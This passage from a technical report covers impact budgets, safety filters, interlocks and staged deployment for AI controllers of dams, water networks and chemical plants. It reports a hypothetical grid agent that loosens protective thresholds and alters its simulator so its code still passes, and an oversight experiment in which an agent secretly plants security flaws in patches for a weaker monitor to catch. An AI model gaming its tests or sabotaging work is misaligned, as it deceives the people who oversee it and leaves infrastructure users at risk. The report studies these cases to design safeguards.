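A symmetric penalty also discourages improvements. Suppose the AI uses a weather forecast to open the spillway six hours before the fixed rule would, which raises the value for city supply from 57 to 60 and for flood space from 42 to 51. The symmetric penalty is (3 + 9 + 0)/3 = 4. If the early release is worth only 2 in extra electricity and λ is 1, the controller waits until the fixed rule would open the spillway. A penalty that counts only losses would be zero, so it makes more sense here, as long as the AI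 has no access to the off-switch.

The AI can also bring the plant to a state that the fallback can't handle. Suppose it lets the reservoir rise a little each week to generate more power. With a stepwise baseline, the penalty compares each week's rise with what the fallback would do from the current level. Once the reservoir is so full that even the fallback couldn't prevent overtopping in a storm, a further rise adds little or no penalty for that danger. One remedy is to compare the real reservoir with a simulated one that has received the same recorded inflows but has been run by the fallback since the start. Engineers can also forbid any action that would put the plant in a state from which the fallback can't recover, but that is a hard limit rather than a penalty.

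Human operators are harder to use as a baseline because there is no program to run. Designers could train a model on operators' past decisions, but it would copy their mistakes and have little data on rare emergencies. Operators also behave differently once an AI is doing part of their work, so the old records gradually become less relevant.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) uses existing human practice as a standard for judging AI. It describes an imaginary AI agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and whose reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A penalty for departing from current practice would discourage this only if it covered the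 protection settings and the simulator. If the penalty covered only the power supply, the grid might look better than before until a serious fault occurred.

The same paper proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that stays close to a harmless starting policy can do better than that policy even with a flawed reward. The proof shows that a suitable reward and degree of closeness exist, but not how to find them. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that staying close to the starting policy limits how much value the agent can add. Their starting policy is chosen without any knowledge of the environment. Such a policy may be harmless for a coding agent, since random changes to a utility's software are unlikely to be accepted, but random commands to a dam's gates could kill people. An infrastructure controller would have to stay close to a tested fallback instead.

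Later in the year, the same researchers proposed a measure of how badly an AI has performed. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the baseline is the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent and human activity continued. The baseline in their gridworld example is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the state people have already created and 3.7 from improvements they would still make. This baseline is a more demanding standard than today's fallback controller, because a utility without AI would still repair its pumps and train its staff.

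Marklund and colleagues also define a much lower reference point, the value of a world whose state is unrelated to what people want. They measure catastrophe by how far performance falls from the baseline towards that point. If a water system is worth 100 under existing practice and 0 with all its benefits lost, performance of 60 or below is catastrophic to degree 0.4.

Their definition uses expected performance, which can hide a rare disaster. Suppose an AI controller has a 99% chance of raising the system's value to 105 and a 1% chance of reducing it to 0. The expected value is 103.95, so the controller is an improvement by this definition. Someone approving a controller for a city's water would also need to know about the 1% risk.

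### How the assumptions fare in each sector

The judgements in this table assume that engineers have a tested fallback to use as the baseline. Where an assumption fails, a hard limit on the controller's actions is usually safer than a penalty.

| Sector | Holds | Can be repaired | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Quick effects: flows and voltages respond within seconds | Harmless default: tested switching rules. Prediction: a model with the generators' real trip settings. Goals: limits on lines and voltages | One agent: generators, relays and neighbouring operators also act |
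| Chemical plant | One agent, if the AI runs a single, well-separated unit | Harmless default: the conventional controller. Prediction: only within the range of past operation. Goals: limits on temperature, pressure and product quality | Quick effects: corrosion and catalyst damage can build up over months |
| Water system | Prediction, for flows and levels over a few hours | Harmless default: release rules and dosing that follows the flow. Goals: pressure and quality in each district. One agent: shared plans with other dams on the river | Quick effects: illness, pipe corrosion and drought appear late |
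| Climate cooling | None, once cooling has begun | Harmless default: a slow, planned phase-out. Prediction: averages over many model runs | Goals: countries want different climates. Quick effects: some take decades. One agent: several governments may act |

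## How to set an impact budget and enforce it, with water systems as the example

A controller with an impact penalty will still make a large change if the reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty. In the reservoir example with λ = 1, the small release scored 3.67 and the large one −1.67, so the hydroelectric controller made the small release. If the price of electricity triples, the task rewards rise from 6 and 20 to 18 and 60. The scores become 15.67 and 38.33, and the controller makes the large release. An impact budget that capped the mean change at 10 would rule out the large release at any electricity price, because its mean change is 21.67.

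A budget therefore suits harms that people would not accept in return for more output. It is also blunter than a penalty. Opening the spillway in a flood counts as a mean change of 35, so the same cap would stop the controller from doing it unless engineers measured the change against a fallback rule that also opens the spillway.

### Budgets on average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning builds a budget into training. Besides the reward r, the designer defines a cost c, such as the amount by which a release exceeds what the river channel can carry, and sets a budget d. The agent then has to solve this problem:

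maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

The usual method turns the limit into a penalty of adjustable strength λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. The agent maximises its return minus λ times its cost, and after each round of training the program updates λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))

The step size η (eta) sets how fast λ changes. λ rises while the agent's impact is over budget, which increases the penalty on impact, and falls while the agent is under budget.

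Suppose a controller can run a reservoir gently, for a weekly reward of 60 and a cost of 2, or aggressively, for a reward of 100 and a cost of 10. The budget is 4. Aggressive operation scores higher when 100 − 10λ > 60 − 2λ, or when λ is below 5. Starting from λ = 0 with η = 0.5, the controller is aggressive for two rounds, which raises λ to 3 and then to 6. It then switches to gentle operation, and λ falls by 1 a round until it reaches 5, when the controller becomes aggressive again. Over time, it is aggressive in about one round out of four, for an average cost of 4 and an average reward of 70.

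That is the best answer to the problem as stated, but every fourth week the impact is two and a half times the budget. A hard weekly limit of 4 would allow only gentle operation, with a reward of 60.

A limit on the average excess can also allow a disaster. If a controller stays within the channel's capacity on 999 days out of 1,000 and exceeds it by 1,000 cubic metres per second (m³/s) on the other, its average excess is only 1 m³/s. A designer can instead limit the average over the worst 1% of days, a measure called conditional value at risk. The worst ten days in this example average 100 m³/s, so the controller would fail a limit of 1 m³/s. Estimating this measure requires good data on rare days, and most water systems lack that data.

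*Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that constrained methods improve average compliance but do not certify the worst case, and that one violation during live operation can be unacceptable. The paper instead uses residual reinforcement learning to control pumps that store energy by lifting water uphill. In this method, a learned program adds a correction to a conventional controller's output, and engineers can cap the size of that correction.

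A learned multiplier also goes out of date. If the designer freezes λ at 5 after training and electricity prices then double, aggressive operation scores 150 and gentle operation 110. The controller will choose aggressive operation every week, with an average impact of 10. Something outside the learned program must enforce the budget if it is to hold when prices change.

### What the budget counts, and over what period

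A designer has to decide what to measure before setting a limit. Movements of a gate or pump are easy to measure but only loosely related to harm. Harm, such as dead fish, usually shows up too late to act on. Most water rules use flow, pressure and concentration, which lie between equipment movements and harm.

The count should include movements in both directions. A release that rises by 1,000 m³/s and falls again has a net change of zero, but people and fish downstream have been through a flood and a drop. However, counting both directions can leave a controller without enough budget to reverse its own changes. If it may change its release by a total of 10,000 units a day and uses 8,000 to open a gate, it has only 2,000 left to close the gate. The enforcing program should therefore hold back enough of the budget to undo whatever the controller has done, or exempt corrections that people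 order.

Most systems need a limit on each action and a limit on the total. A controller capped at 100 units per adjustment can still move 6,000 units in an hour if it adjusts once a minute. A cumulative limit would cap the hourly total, but on its own it would let the controller use the whole amount in one step.

A limit set over a longer period allows a larger burst. A discharger with a limit of 3,650 kilograms a year could release 10 kilograms a day or the whole amount in one afternoon. In 2006, a US appeals court rejected annual and seasonal pollution limits for the Anacostia River in Washington because the law requires daily ones. Even a daily limit that resets at midnight lets a controller use one day's allowance at 11 p.m. and the next day's at 1 a.m. A limit on any 24 consecutive hours prevents this.

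Whether the budget should refill depends on whether the harm fades. Oxygen in a river recovers within days of a small sewage spill, so an allowance can recover too. Mercury stays in the sediment for decades, and a budget for it should only run down. For harms that fade, a simple rule adds an amount r each day to an account that can hold at most B:

balance tomorrow = min(B, balance today − today's spending + r)

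If the controller can never spend more than its balance, its spending over any T consecutive days is at most B + r(T − 1). With a cap of B = 300 and a daily allowance of r = 100, it can spend at most 300 in a day and 900 in a week. The designer should check both figures against what the river can tolerate. Without the cap, a controller that had spent nothing for a year could spend a year's allowance at once.

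### Ten controllers on one river

Suppose ten dams feed one river, and a town downstream floods if the flow rises by more than 600 m³/s. Engineers check each dam separately, find that an extra 100 m³/s does no harm, and give each dam's AI controller a budget of 100 m³/s. If all ten controllers use their full budgets at once, the flow rises by 1,000 m³/s and the town floods, even though each controller stayed within its limit.

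Ten copies of the same model, given the same electricity prices, are more likely to open dam gates in the same hour than ten independent operators. Releases made at different times can also arrive together. Water from a dam six hours upstream of a town arrives at the same time as water that a nearby dam releases six hours later.

Pipe networks behave similarly. If each of ten pumping stations lowers the pressure at a shared junction by an acceptable 3 metres of head, together they can lower it by 30 metres or more, because friction grows faster than flow. The upper floors of buildings may then lose their water supply.

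Equal shares of 60 m³/s would protect the town but waste capacity on days when only two dams need to release water. Alternatively, each dam could have a guaranteed 30 m³/s, with a central program lending out the other 300 m³/s for one hour at a time. The program would have to count each release according to when it reaches the town. If a dam lost its connection, its loan would expire and it would return to 30 m³/s. Because each dam has limits on how fast it can reduce its flow, the program should set the expiry early enough to leave time for the reduction.

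US water law has a similar procedure. A total maximum daily load is the largest amount of a pollutant that a river or lake can receive in a day while still meeting its quality standards. Regulators divide it up:

total maximum daily load = shares for permitted dischargers + share for runoff and natural sources + margin of safety

Suppose the total is 1,000 kilograms, runoff and natural sources account for 400, and regulators reserve 100 as a margin. Ten treatment works could then discharge 50 kilograms each. The calculation starts with how much the river can bear and then sets a limit for each discharger. Limits for AI controllers should be set in the same order. The engineers in the dam example made the mistake of starting with each dam.

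The procedure has two weaknesses that an AI budget would share. Treatment works need discharge permits, which regulators can enforce, but most farms need no such federal permit for their runoff. If a storm washes 700 kilograms off the fields, the river receives 1,200 kilograms even though every treatment works complies. Dilution also varies. In a river that carries 1 m³/s, 50 kilograms a day adds about 0.6 milligrams per litre, but in a drought that cuts the flow to a quarter, it adds about 2.3. A controller's allowance should therefore shrink when the measured flow falls.

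### The limits at Glen Canyon Dam

Glen Canyon Dam in Arizona holds back Lake Powell on the Colorado River. The water is most valuable for generating power when electricity demand peaks, but large daily swings in releases endanger people in the Grand Canyon downstream and erode its sandbars. The Department of the Interior's *Record of Decision, Glen Canyon Dam Long-Term Experimental and Management Plan* (2016) limits releases for 20 years. The figures are in cubic feet per second (cfs), and 1,000 cfs is about 28 m³/s.

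| Rule | Limit | Kind of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Change within an hour | Up by 4,000 cfs, down by 2,500 cfs | Rate |
| Range within a day | 9 times the month's volume in thousand acre-feet (10 times from June to August), at most 8,000 cfs | Cumulative, and smaller in dry months |
| Minimum flow | 8,000 cfs from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., 5,000 cfs at night | Floor |
| Maximum flow | 25,000 cfs in normal operation | Ceiling |
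| Artificial autumn floods longer than 96 hours | Four over the life of the plan | Total that never refills |

The artificial floods, of up to 45,000 cfs, rebuild sandbars. The plan also sets a shared allowance for autumn and spring floods, so a long autumn flood rules out a spring one in the same water year.

These limits appear to still be in force as of December 2026. In August, the Department of the Interior's *Record of Decision, Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) set out how officials will decide each year's operation of Lake Powell and Lake Mead from 2027 to 2036. It states that the department intends to keep operations consistent with each facility's existing decision.

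The actual schedule follows the formula closely. *Glen Canyon Dam* (2024), a status page from the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dam, lists a planned release of 600,000 acre-feet for December 2024. Hourly releases were to vary between 7,111 and 12,511 cfs, a range of 5,400 cfs, or exactly 9 times 600.

A reviewer of an AI budget should ask whose tolerance it reflects and whether anyone has checked it since it was set. For example, a 1996 decision set the cap of 8,000 cfs on the daily range to address safety, recreation and sediment. The cap was considered suitable for recreation because of a 1987 survey in which river guides said how much change was tolerable. The analysis for the 2016 plan found no new evidence against the cap.

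### How long a correction takes

Suppose an AI controller running the dam raised the release by 8,000 cfs by mistake. At the permitted rates, the increase would take 2 hours and the reversal 3.2 hours (8,000 ÷ 2,500). Before 2017, when the limit on reductions was 1,500 cfs an hour, the reversal would have taken 5.3 hours. Even if operators caught the mistake at the peak, the dam would release about 1,060 acre-feet (1.3 million cubic metres) of extra water while the flow came down, and nobody could return that water to the reservoir.

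Each hour of mistaken increase takes 1.6 hours to reverse, so an hour's delay in detecting the mistake adds 2.6 hours to the total recovery time. If the recovery window is four hours, operators have to begin the correction within about 92 minutes, because the reversal takes the other 148. They have even less time if people far from the dam are to be covered, because the corrected flow still has to travel downstream.

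A mistaken reduction is easier to correct than a mistaken increase, because the dam can raise its release faster than it can lower it. An AI controller's budget should therefore allow larger reductions than increases. If engineers want to be able to reverse any unchecked change within an hour, the AI may reduce the release by up to 4,000 cfs but raise it by only 2,500 cfs before a person reviews the change. Both figures are well below the 8,000 cfs that the dam's daily rule allows in a high-volume month.

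The limit on reductions is worth keeping because an abrupt correction can make the river drop quickly and strand fish and boats. But the limit should give way when people are in danger. The 2016 decision lets managers depart from normal operations to protect the dam or the public, and the Bureau of Reclamation can use the power plant's full range in a grid emergency. With an AI controller, only a person or an interlock should be able to declare such an exception. If the AI could declare one, training would reward it for finding emergencies.

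The daily range leaves another gap because it applies to hourly averages. To steady the grid, the dam also adjusts its flow by up to about 1,300 cfs above or below the schedule. A full swing is about 2,600 cfs, and it can cancel out within the hour. The Bureau says these swings normally have little or no noticeable effect on the river downstream. An AI controller that learned to exploit hourly averages might produce larger swings, so its budget should also cover minute-by-minute flow.

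Hard limits can also come into conflict. The minimum flows average 6,500 cfs over a day, or about 4.7 million acre-feet a year. The 2016 plan's main example is a year with a release of 8.23 million acre-feet, of which the minimum flows take up 57%. After the lowest snowpack on record, officials cut the 2026 release to 6.0 million acre-feet, which raised that share to 78%. The plan's table of monthly volumes does not go below 7 million acre-feet a year. If the supply fell much further, no schedule could satisfy every rule. Designers should therefore rank a controller's limits in advance, for example by putting the dam's safety above minimum flows and minimum flows above the daily range.

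### Rate limits, safety filters and interlocks

The AI should not be able to change its own budget, so enforcement has to run on separate equipment. The simplest form is a rate limiter, a few lines of code in the plant's conventional control system. For example, if a pump is running at 500 cubic metres an hour (m³/h) and its flow can change by at most 50 m³/h per step, the limiter reduces an AI command of 700 m³/h to 550. A second program tracks how much of the total budget the AI has used and hands the plant to the fallback controller when little is left. Holding the equipment at its current settings instead could be dangerous, because a running pump would keep filling its tank.

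A rate limit takes no account of how close the plant is to danger. A safety filter does, by checking each proposed action against a model of the plant and altering it if the result would be unsafe. Many filters use a control barrier function, h(x), which measures the remaining margin in state x. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at the edge. In a version that works in discrete steps, the filter requires

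h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − k) × h(xₜ)

where k is a number between 0 and 1. In words, no step may use up more than the fraction k of the margin that is left. Among the actions that satisfy the condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the AI's proposal.

A tank that overflows at a depth of 5 metres and now holds 4 has a margin h of 1 metre. With k = 0.2, the margin after the next step must be at least 0.8 metres, so the water can rise by up to 0.2 metres. If it rises that much, the following step allows 0.16 metres. The allowance keeps shrinking in this way, so the level can approach the rim but never reach it. Suppose the tank's floor covers 500 square metres, each step lasts 10 minutes and customers draw 200 m³/h. The AI proposes to pump in 900 m³/h, which would raise the level by 0.23 metres. The filter cuts the inflow to 800 m³/h, which raises the level by the permitted 0.2 metres.

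The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. If customers draw 100 m³/h instead of the 200 the model assumes, the level rises by 0.23 metres despite the filter. Engineers can allow for this by assuming the lowest plausible demand. They also have to include the equipment's limits in the calculation. If a pump can slow down by only 50 m³/h per step, a filter that doesn't account for this may act too late to prevent an overflow. The safe region in the formula should therefore be the recoverable region, which contains only the states from which the available controls can still return the plant to normal operation.

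Filtering is harder when actions take time to have an effect. Chlorine added at a treatment works may take a day to reach the end of the pipes, so the filter has to account for all the doses already on their way. A filter also can't help if a storm brings in more water than the gates can let out.

Interlocks come last and should not depend on the AI, the filter or the filter's model. In the tank, a float switch at 4.9 metres could cut power to the pumps. It should rarely trip. If it trips every week, either engineers have set the filter too loosely or its model is wrong.

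### Adjusting caution during operation

Fixed limits don't determine how cautious a controller should be within them. Overman and Bayati adjust that caution from experience by changing λ, the strength of their penalty. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's rating of an action differs from its rating of the baseline action. For a waterworks, the overseers could be a pressure model, a water-quality model and a program that checks for unusual readings.

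After each decision, the method observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates λ:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here α is the failure rate people are willing to accept. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a failure raises λ by 0.285 and each safe decision lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen safe decisions therefore cancel one failure, so λ stays level overall when one decision in 20, or 5%, fails.

Overman and Bayati prove that after n decisions the average loss is at most

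α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ̄ is a value high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline. The result requires no assumption about how often dangerous situations arise, and it holds even if an adversary picks them. It does require the baseline action to cause no loss. If λ̄ = 3, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.3, the bound for a 5% target is 16% after 100 decisions and 6.1% after 1,000.

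If losses become known only after a delay of up to D decisions, the bound grows by D/n. If a controller makes one decision a day and its harms take six months to appear, the delay still adds 18 percentage points to the bound after 1,000 days. How well the overseers notice harm also matters. If a harmful action gains at most B in utility over the baseline and changes the overseers' total rating by at least m, then λ = B/m is enough to block it. If the overseers barely notice the harm, m is small, so λ has to be very high, which also blocks many harmless actions.

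The main experiment used 300 real software issues. An AI agent wrote three patches for each issue, with low, medium and high effort. There was a 50% chance that the agent had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the high-effort patch. A weaker model rated every patch in ten calls, each with only four random files from the project for context. The low-effort patch was the baseline.

| Setting | Flawed patches accepted | Issues solved |
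|---|---|---|
| Always the low-effort patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method met its targets, but at the 5% target it kept only about a seventh of the improvement that the agent could achieve without oversight. When the researchers raised the share of sabotaged patches from 20% to 80% partway through, the method's failure rate stayed within about 2 points of the target, while the failure rate of an adjustable majority vote rose well above it.

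In a text-based game that records ethical violations, the trade-off was milder. Without oversight, the agent had a violation rate of 21.5% and earned a reward of 54.0. With a target of 15%, the rate was 12.7% and the reward was 55.5. With a target of 5%, the rate slightly exceeded the target at 6.2%, and the reward fell to 39.5. Overman and Bayati think 100 steps were too few for the strictest target.

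For a dam or a waterworks, a target rate of serious failures makes little sense. At one decision an hour, even a 1% rate would allow about 88 failures a year. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should complement checks on individual actions. The method could still be useful for events that do no harm themselves. For example, a designer could count a loss each time the safety filter changes the AI's proposal, as long as the baseline action never triggers the filter. The controller would then become more cautious after a series of near misses, while the filter and interlocks continued to enforce the hard limits.

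### Learned control of water, in simulation and in the field

K-water's treatment plants remain the clearest case of learned control in the field, but their models have no reward or cost to constrain. The agent at the Drayton Valley plant only makes predictions. Recent research on controllers that do learn from the consequences of their actions relies heavily on EPANET, a standard program that simulates flow and water quality in pipe networks.

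*Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) used evolution, repeatedly varying and selecting neural networks, to produce controllers for where and when chlorine is injected. The four objectives were to use little chlorine in total, keep concentrations similar everywhere, keep them from exceeding the safe maximum, and spread injections evenly over time. The evolved controllers did better than PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The EPANET simulator was too slow for the many trials that evolution needs, so the researchers tested each controller on a second neural network trained to imitate EPANET. An error in either EPANET or its imitation could make a controller look safer than it would be in real pipes.

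This produced a range of controllers, each with a different trade-off among the four objectives. Because the safe maximum was one of those objectives, a utility could not assume that all the controllers were equally safe. It would have to choose one that stays below the maximum in all its tests, then enforce that maximum with separate equipment.

*WaterAdmin* (2026) divides the work between two kinds of AI. Language-model agents turn information about what is happening in a community into targets, and a smaller learned program, trained on simulated episodes in EPANET, sets the pumps and valves to meet them. This division makes a budget easier to apply because engineers can limit the targets as well as the pumps. It also adds a source of error, since a language model that misinterprets an event could give the wrong target to a controller that works correctly.

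*Gym4ReaL* (2025), a collection of simulated tests for reinforcement learning, includes a town's water network with realistic demand. At each step, the agent chooses which pumps run, so four pumps allow 16 combinations. The objective is to meet as much demand as possible with little risk of overflow. Such tests let researchers compare methods cheaply and without danger to customers. They provide weaker evidence about safety, because the controller can be penalised only for harms the simulator calculates.

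### Harms that a flow or dose limit misses

Pressure surges are one such harm. EPANET treats the flow as a series of steady states, so it doesn't show the pressure wave that runs through a pipe when a valve closes suddenly or a pump stops. For a sudden stop, the rise in pressure is roughly

density of water × speed of the wave × change in the water's speed

Suddenly stopping water that is moving at 1 metre per second raises the pressure by about 10 bar, enough to burst a weak main, assuming a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre and a wave speed of 1,000 metres per second. In a pipe 5 kilometres long, any closure that takes less than 10 seconds counts as sudden. If the budget is enforced only by comparing valve positions every five minutes, a 3-second closure can't be distinguished from a 4-minute one. The valve's motor should therefore have a minimum closing time that no software can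 shorten.

A surge can also contaminate the water, because the low-pressure part of the wave may draw dirty groundwater in through leaks. The chlorine dose at the treatment works would stay within its limit, and a sensor there would not detect the problem. Detecting it requires pressure and chlorine sensors out in the network.

A dam can obey every flow limit and still cause ecological damage. At Glen Canyon, two releases of the same size can have very different effects, depending on whether the water comes from the turbine intakes or from lower outlets that bypass the turbines. As Lake Powell falls, its warm surface gets closer to the turbine intakes. Warmer water downstream helps smallmouth bass breed, and these invasive predators threaten native fish. In 2024, the Bureau of Reclamation used a separate temperature trigger. After three days of river temperatures above a threshold at a point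 far downstream, the Bureau released cool water through the lower outlets from 9 July to 19 November.

Two years later, the conditions were worse. In February, Bureau of Reclamation staff said that record warm releases were likely and could affect downstream ecosystems. They also said that wind had mixed the lake and altered the temperature and dissolved oxygen of the water below the dam (Bureau of Reclamation, 2026). *Officials will not release cool water from a Colorado River reservoir* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that federal officials decided in August against a cool release. The release would have protected a threatened native fish but put more strain on hydropower. Officials made that trade-off openly, but an AI controller with only flow limits would make it by default, because sending warm water through the turbines generates electricity and no rule would account for its temperature.

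Fast water in the lower outlets can form vapour bubbles that collapse and damage the steel, a process called cavitation. Slides from the US–Mexican boundary and water commission, IBWC (2025), list repairs for cavitation damage and a study of erosion below the dam. Under guidance from March 2024, operators should keep flows through the outlets low enough to reduce such damage. A controller that protected fish by using the outlets more would wear out the equipment sooner, so it would need a budget for that wear too.

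Separate budgets for temperature and oxygen require separate predictions. In *Modeled dissolved oxygen and water temperature in the Colorado River* (2026), the US Geological Survey modelled daily temperature and each year's lowest oxygen level under eight ways of managing the river up to 2060. Models like these could help set a controller's limits for a season. They are less useful for checking an individual release, because water temperature depends heavily on the lake's level, which results from months of earlier decisions. A temperature budget would therefore have to constrain the seasonal plan, well before the controller chooses the next hour's flow.

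## Moving an AI controller from simulator to live control in chemical plants

Hard limits keep a controller's mistakes small, but they don't show whether the controller is good enough to run a plant. Engineers have to find that out in stages, giving the controller more authority as the evidence improves. The best-known example in the chemical industry is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The chemical company JSR owned the column until April 2022, when it sold the business that became ENEOS Materials. The automation company Yokogawa supplied the AI, a reinforcement learning program it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

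### Choosing the task

Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the hydrocarbons mixed with it, and product quality suffers if the liquid level in the column swings. Steam and a varying supply of waste heat from other processes heat the column. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the level steady while using as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Attempts to automate these valves with conventional methods had failed, partly because the weather kept disturbing the column.

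Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, described the project at a Yokogawa conference in 2026. His team kept conventional control wherever it already worked, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article in Control Global. They looked for a task that still needed frequent adjustment and had a clear objective, useful data and a real effect on stability, quality and energy use.

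These criteria cover the benefits of automation, but a designer also has to consider how bad an error could be. A small error in a column's liquid level spoils some product, but a large one can kill people. In 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation column during a restart, and the explosion that followed killed 15 people. The Yokkaichi column was a reasonable choice only because separate safety equipment already protected it.

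The task was also slow enough for operators to enter each new valve setting by hand, so they could test the AI's control on the real column before it could set the valves itself.

### The simulator and the engineering review

Yokogawa trained the AI on a simulator of the column, so its trial and error did not affect the plant. Training took about 30 trials, according to *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, an article in Chemical Processing by a Yokogawa vice president.

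Yokogawa (2022) lists the checks that followed. Engineers used past operating records to check whether the AI's control was stable and how it responded to problems. They then used live readings to check again for stability, and to see whether the product met its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the AI's instructions. Sakura says the team went back to training if the model's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear.

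Old records are better for testing single decisions than sequences of decisions. Suppose the AI would have opened a valve to 40% at 10:00, when the operator chose 50%. The readings at 10:15 reflect the operator's choice, so the record can't show how the AI would have responded to the results of its own choice. A simulator can show this, but only as accurately as it imitates the column.

*Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), a Japanese government document from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, lists the requirements for the butadiene column. The AI's output had to stay within the equipment's safe operating range, remain accurate under varied conditions and save energy. Engineers tested it on a year of plant data. Another design in the document, by ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks, must also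 warn operators when the plant enters conditions outside the AI's training. The document lists no such requirement for the butadiene column, but a reviewer should ask for one, because a learned program will produce a valve setting for any set of readings, including those unlike its training data.

In Yokogawa's newer workflow for the same algorithm, a deep-learning program builds the simulator from two years of process history, according to PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025). Engineers don't have to model the plant by hand, but the records of a well-run plant contain little about dangerous conditions. The simulated readings from the neural networks at the Drayton Valley filtration plant soon collapsed, which is a reason to test such a simulator thoroughly before training a controller on it.

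### Six months of entering settings by hand

In the next stage, which lasted six months, operators reviewed the AI's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system (DCS), the computers that run the plant's ordinary control loops. If the AI made a recommendation every 15 minutes, day and night, the operators reviewed about 17,500 of them.

This stage tested the AI on the real column, including sequences of its own actions, and gave operators time to understand it. But it tested the AI and the operators together. If operators rejected even 2% of the recommendations, they stopped about 350 settings that the AI would have carried out in closed loop. Those rejections are probably the most useful data from this stage, but the companies' accounts don't include the number. Before closing the loop, engineers should run each rejected setting through the simulator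 to check whether the operator or the AI was right.

### Closing the loop

Before the AI took control, the plant's technical team checked that it worked correctly with the safety and alarm systems. The AI then set the two valves directly, without a conventional control loop in between. Rule-based limits, a simple kind of safety filter, restricted what it could do, and the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. The companies had also planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. Operators could switch it off and return to conventional operation, which requires people who still know how to work the valves.

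According to Chemical Processing, the criterion for success was at least 30 days entirely under the AI's control before a scheduled maintenance shutdown. The AI ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Sakura reports that operators never took over manually and that all product met its specification.

Setting the criterion in advance was good practice, and the shutdown gave the trial a natural end, but rewarding an unbroken run is risky. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls operators phoning several times during the 35 days to ask if they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Stopping it would have broken the run, so their managers had a reason to tell them to wait. The AI turned out to be fine, but "no manual takeover" is weaker evidence if operators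 ask for permission first. A better criterion would let operators stop the AI whenever they have doubts, without counting a cautious stop as a failure.

### Results, and who reports them

The test had covered only five weeks of winter, so it resumed after the shutdown to include summer conditions. Yokogawa (2023) reports that, over almost a year, the AI kept the column stable while the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C. The AI used 40% less steam than manual control. That percentage is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the column's liquid level, not the plant's total steam use. ENEOS Materials officially adopted the AI in March 2023. Sakura said that by 2026 it had run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without problems related to the model.

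Staff told Yokogawa that the AI keeps the level within 5% of its target and that they want to reach 2%. The AI was therefore good enough to adopt even though it was not yet as accurate as they wanted.

All these results come from the company that sells the AI or the company that uses it. Their accounts agree on the main figures, and four years of routine use is evidence that the AI doesn't perform badly. But neither company reports how often the AI reached its rule-based limits, or how often operators have switched it off since the first trial. A buyer should ask for both numbers. Neither company mentions an impact penalty, and the protection came from a narrow task, existing equipment and limits outside the AI.

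### The Fadhili gas plant

In October 2025, Yokogawa and the oil company Saudi Aramco announced a larger project at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several coordinated AI agents control acid gas removal, in which a chemical called amine absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Steam then drives out the absorbed gases so that the plant can reuse the amine. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents at Fadhili* and Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025) give the same results, which the two companies supplied.

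| | Yokkaichi | Fadhili |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI controls | Two valves on one column | The core process of a gas treatment unit |
| What the stages extended | Authority, from simulator to advice to closed loop | Area, from one section to the next in three phases |
| Reported savings | About 40% of the steam for level control | 10–15% of amine and steam, about 5% of power |
| Operators' role | No takeover in the first 35 days | Much less manual intervention than before |
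| Evidence | More than four years of use | Initial results, with a detailed evaluation under way |

When AI control extends beyond a single column, an agent that performed well while people ran the neighbouring section encounters different behaviour once a second agent takes over there. Each phase therefore weakens some of the evidence from the one before. More combinations of faults also become possible. If a unit has three agents and any of them may be switched off, there are eight combinations of agents on and off, and engineers need to know that the plant is safe in all of them.

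### What a clean record proves

One member of staff at Yokkaichi put the AI's reliability at 100%. No clean record can prove that, but it can limit how high the failure rate is likely to be. Suppose the AI fails at a constant average rate of f per hour, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance of getting through T hours without a failure is

e^(−fT)

The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%. At any higher rate, the clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. Solving for f gives

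f = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

After 840 hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3.6 per 1,000 hours, or one every 12 days. After four years without a failure, or roughly 35,000 hours, the bound falls to about 9 per 100,000 hours, or one every 16 months. It is still that high because a controller that fails every 16 months on average has a 5% chance of running for four years without a failure.

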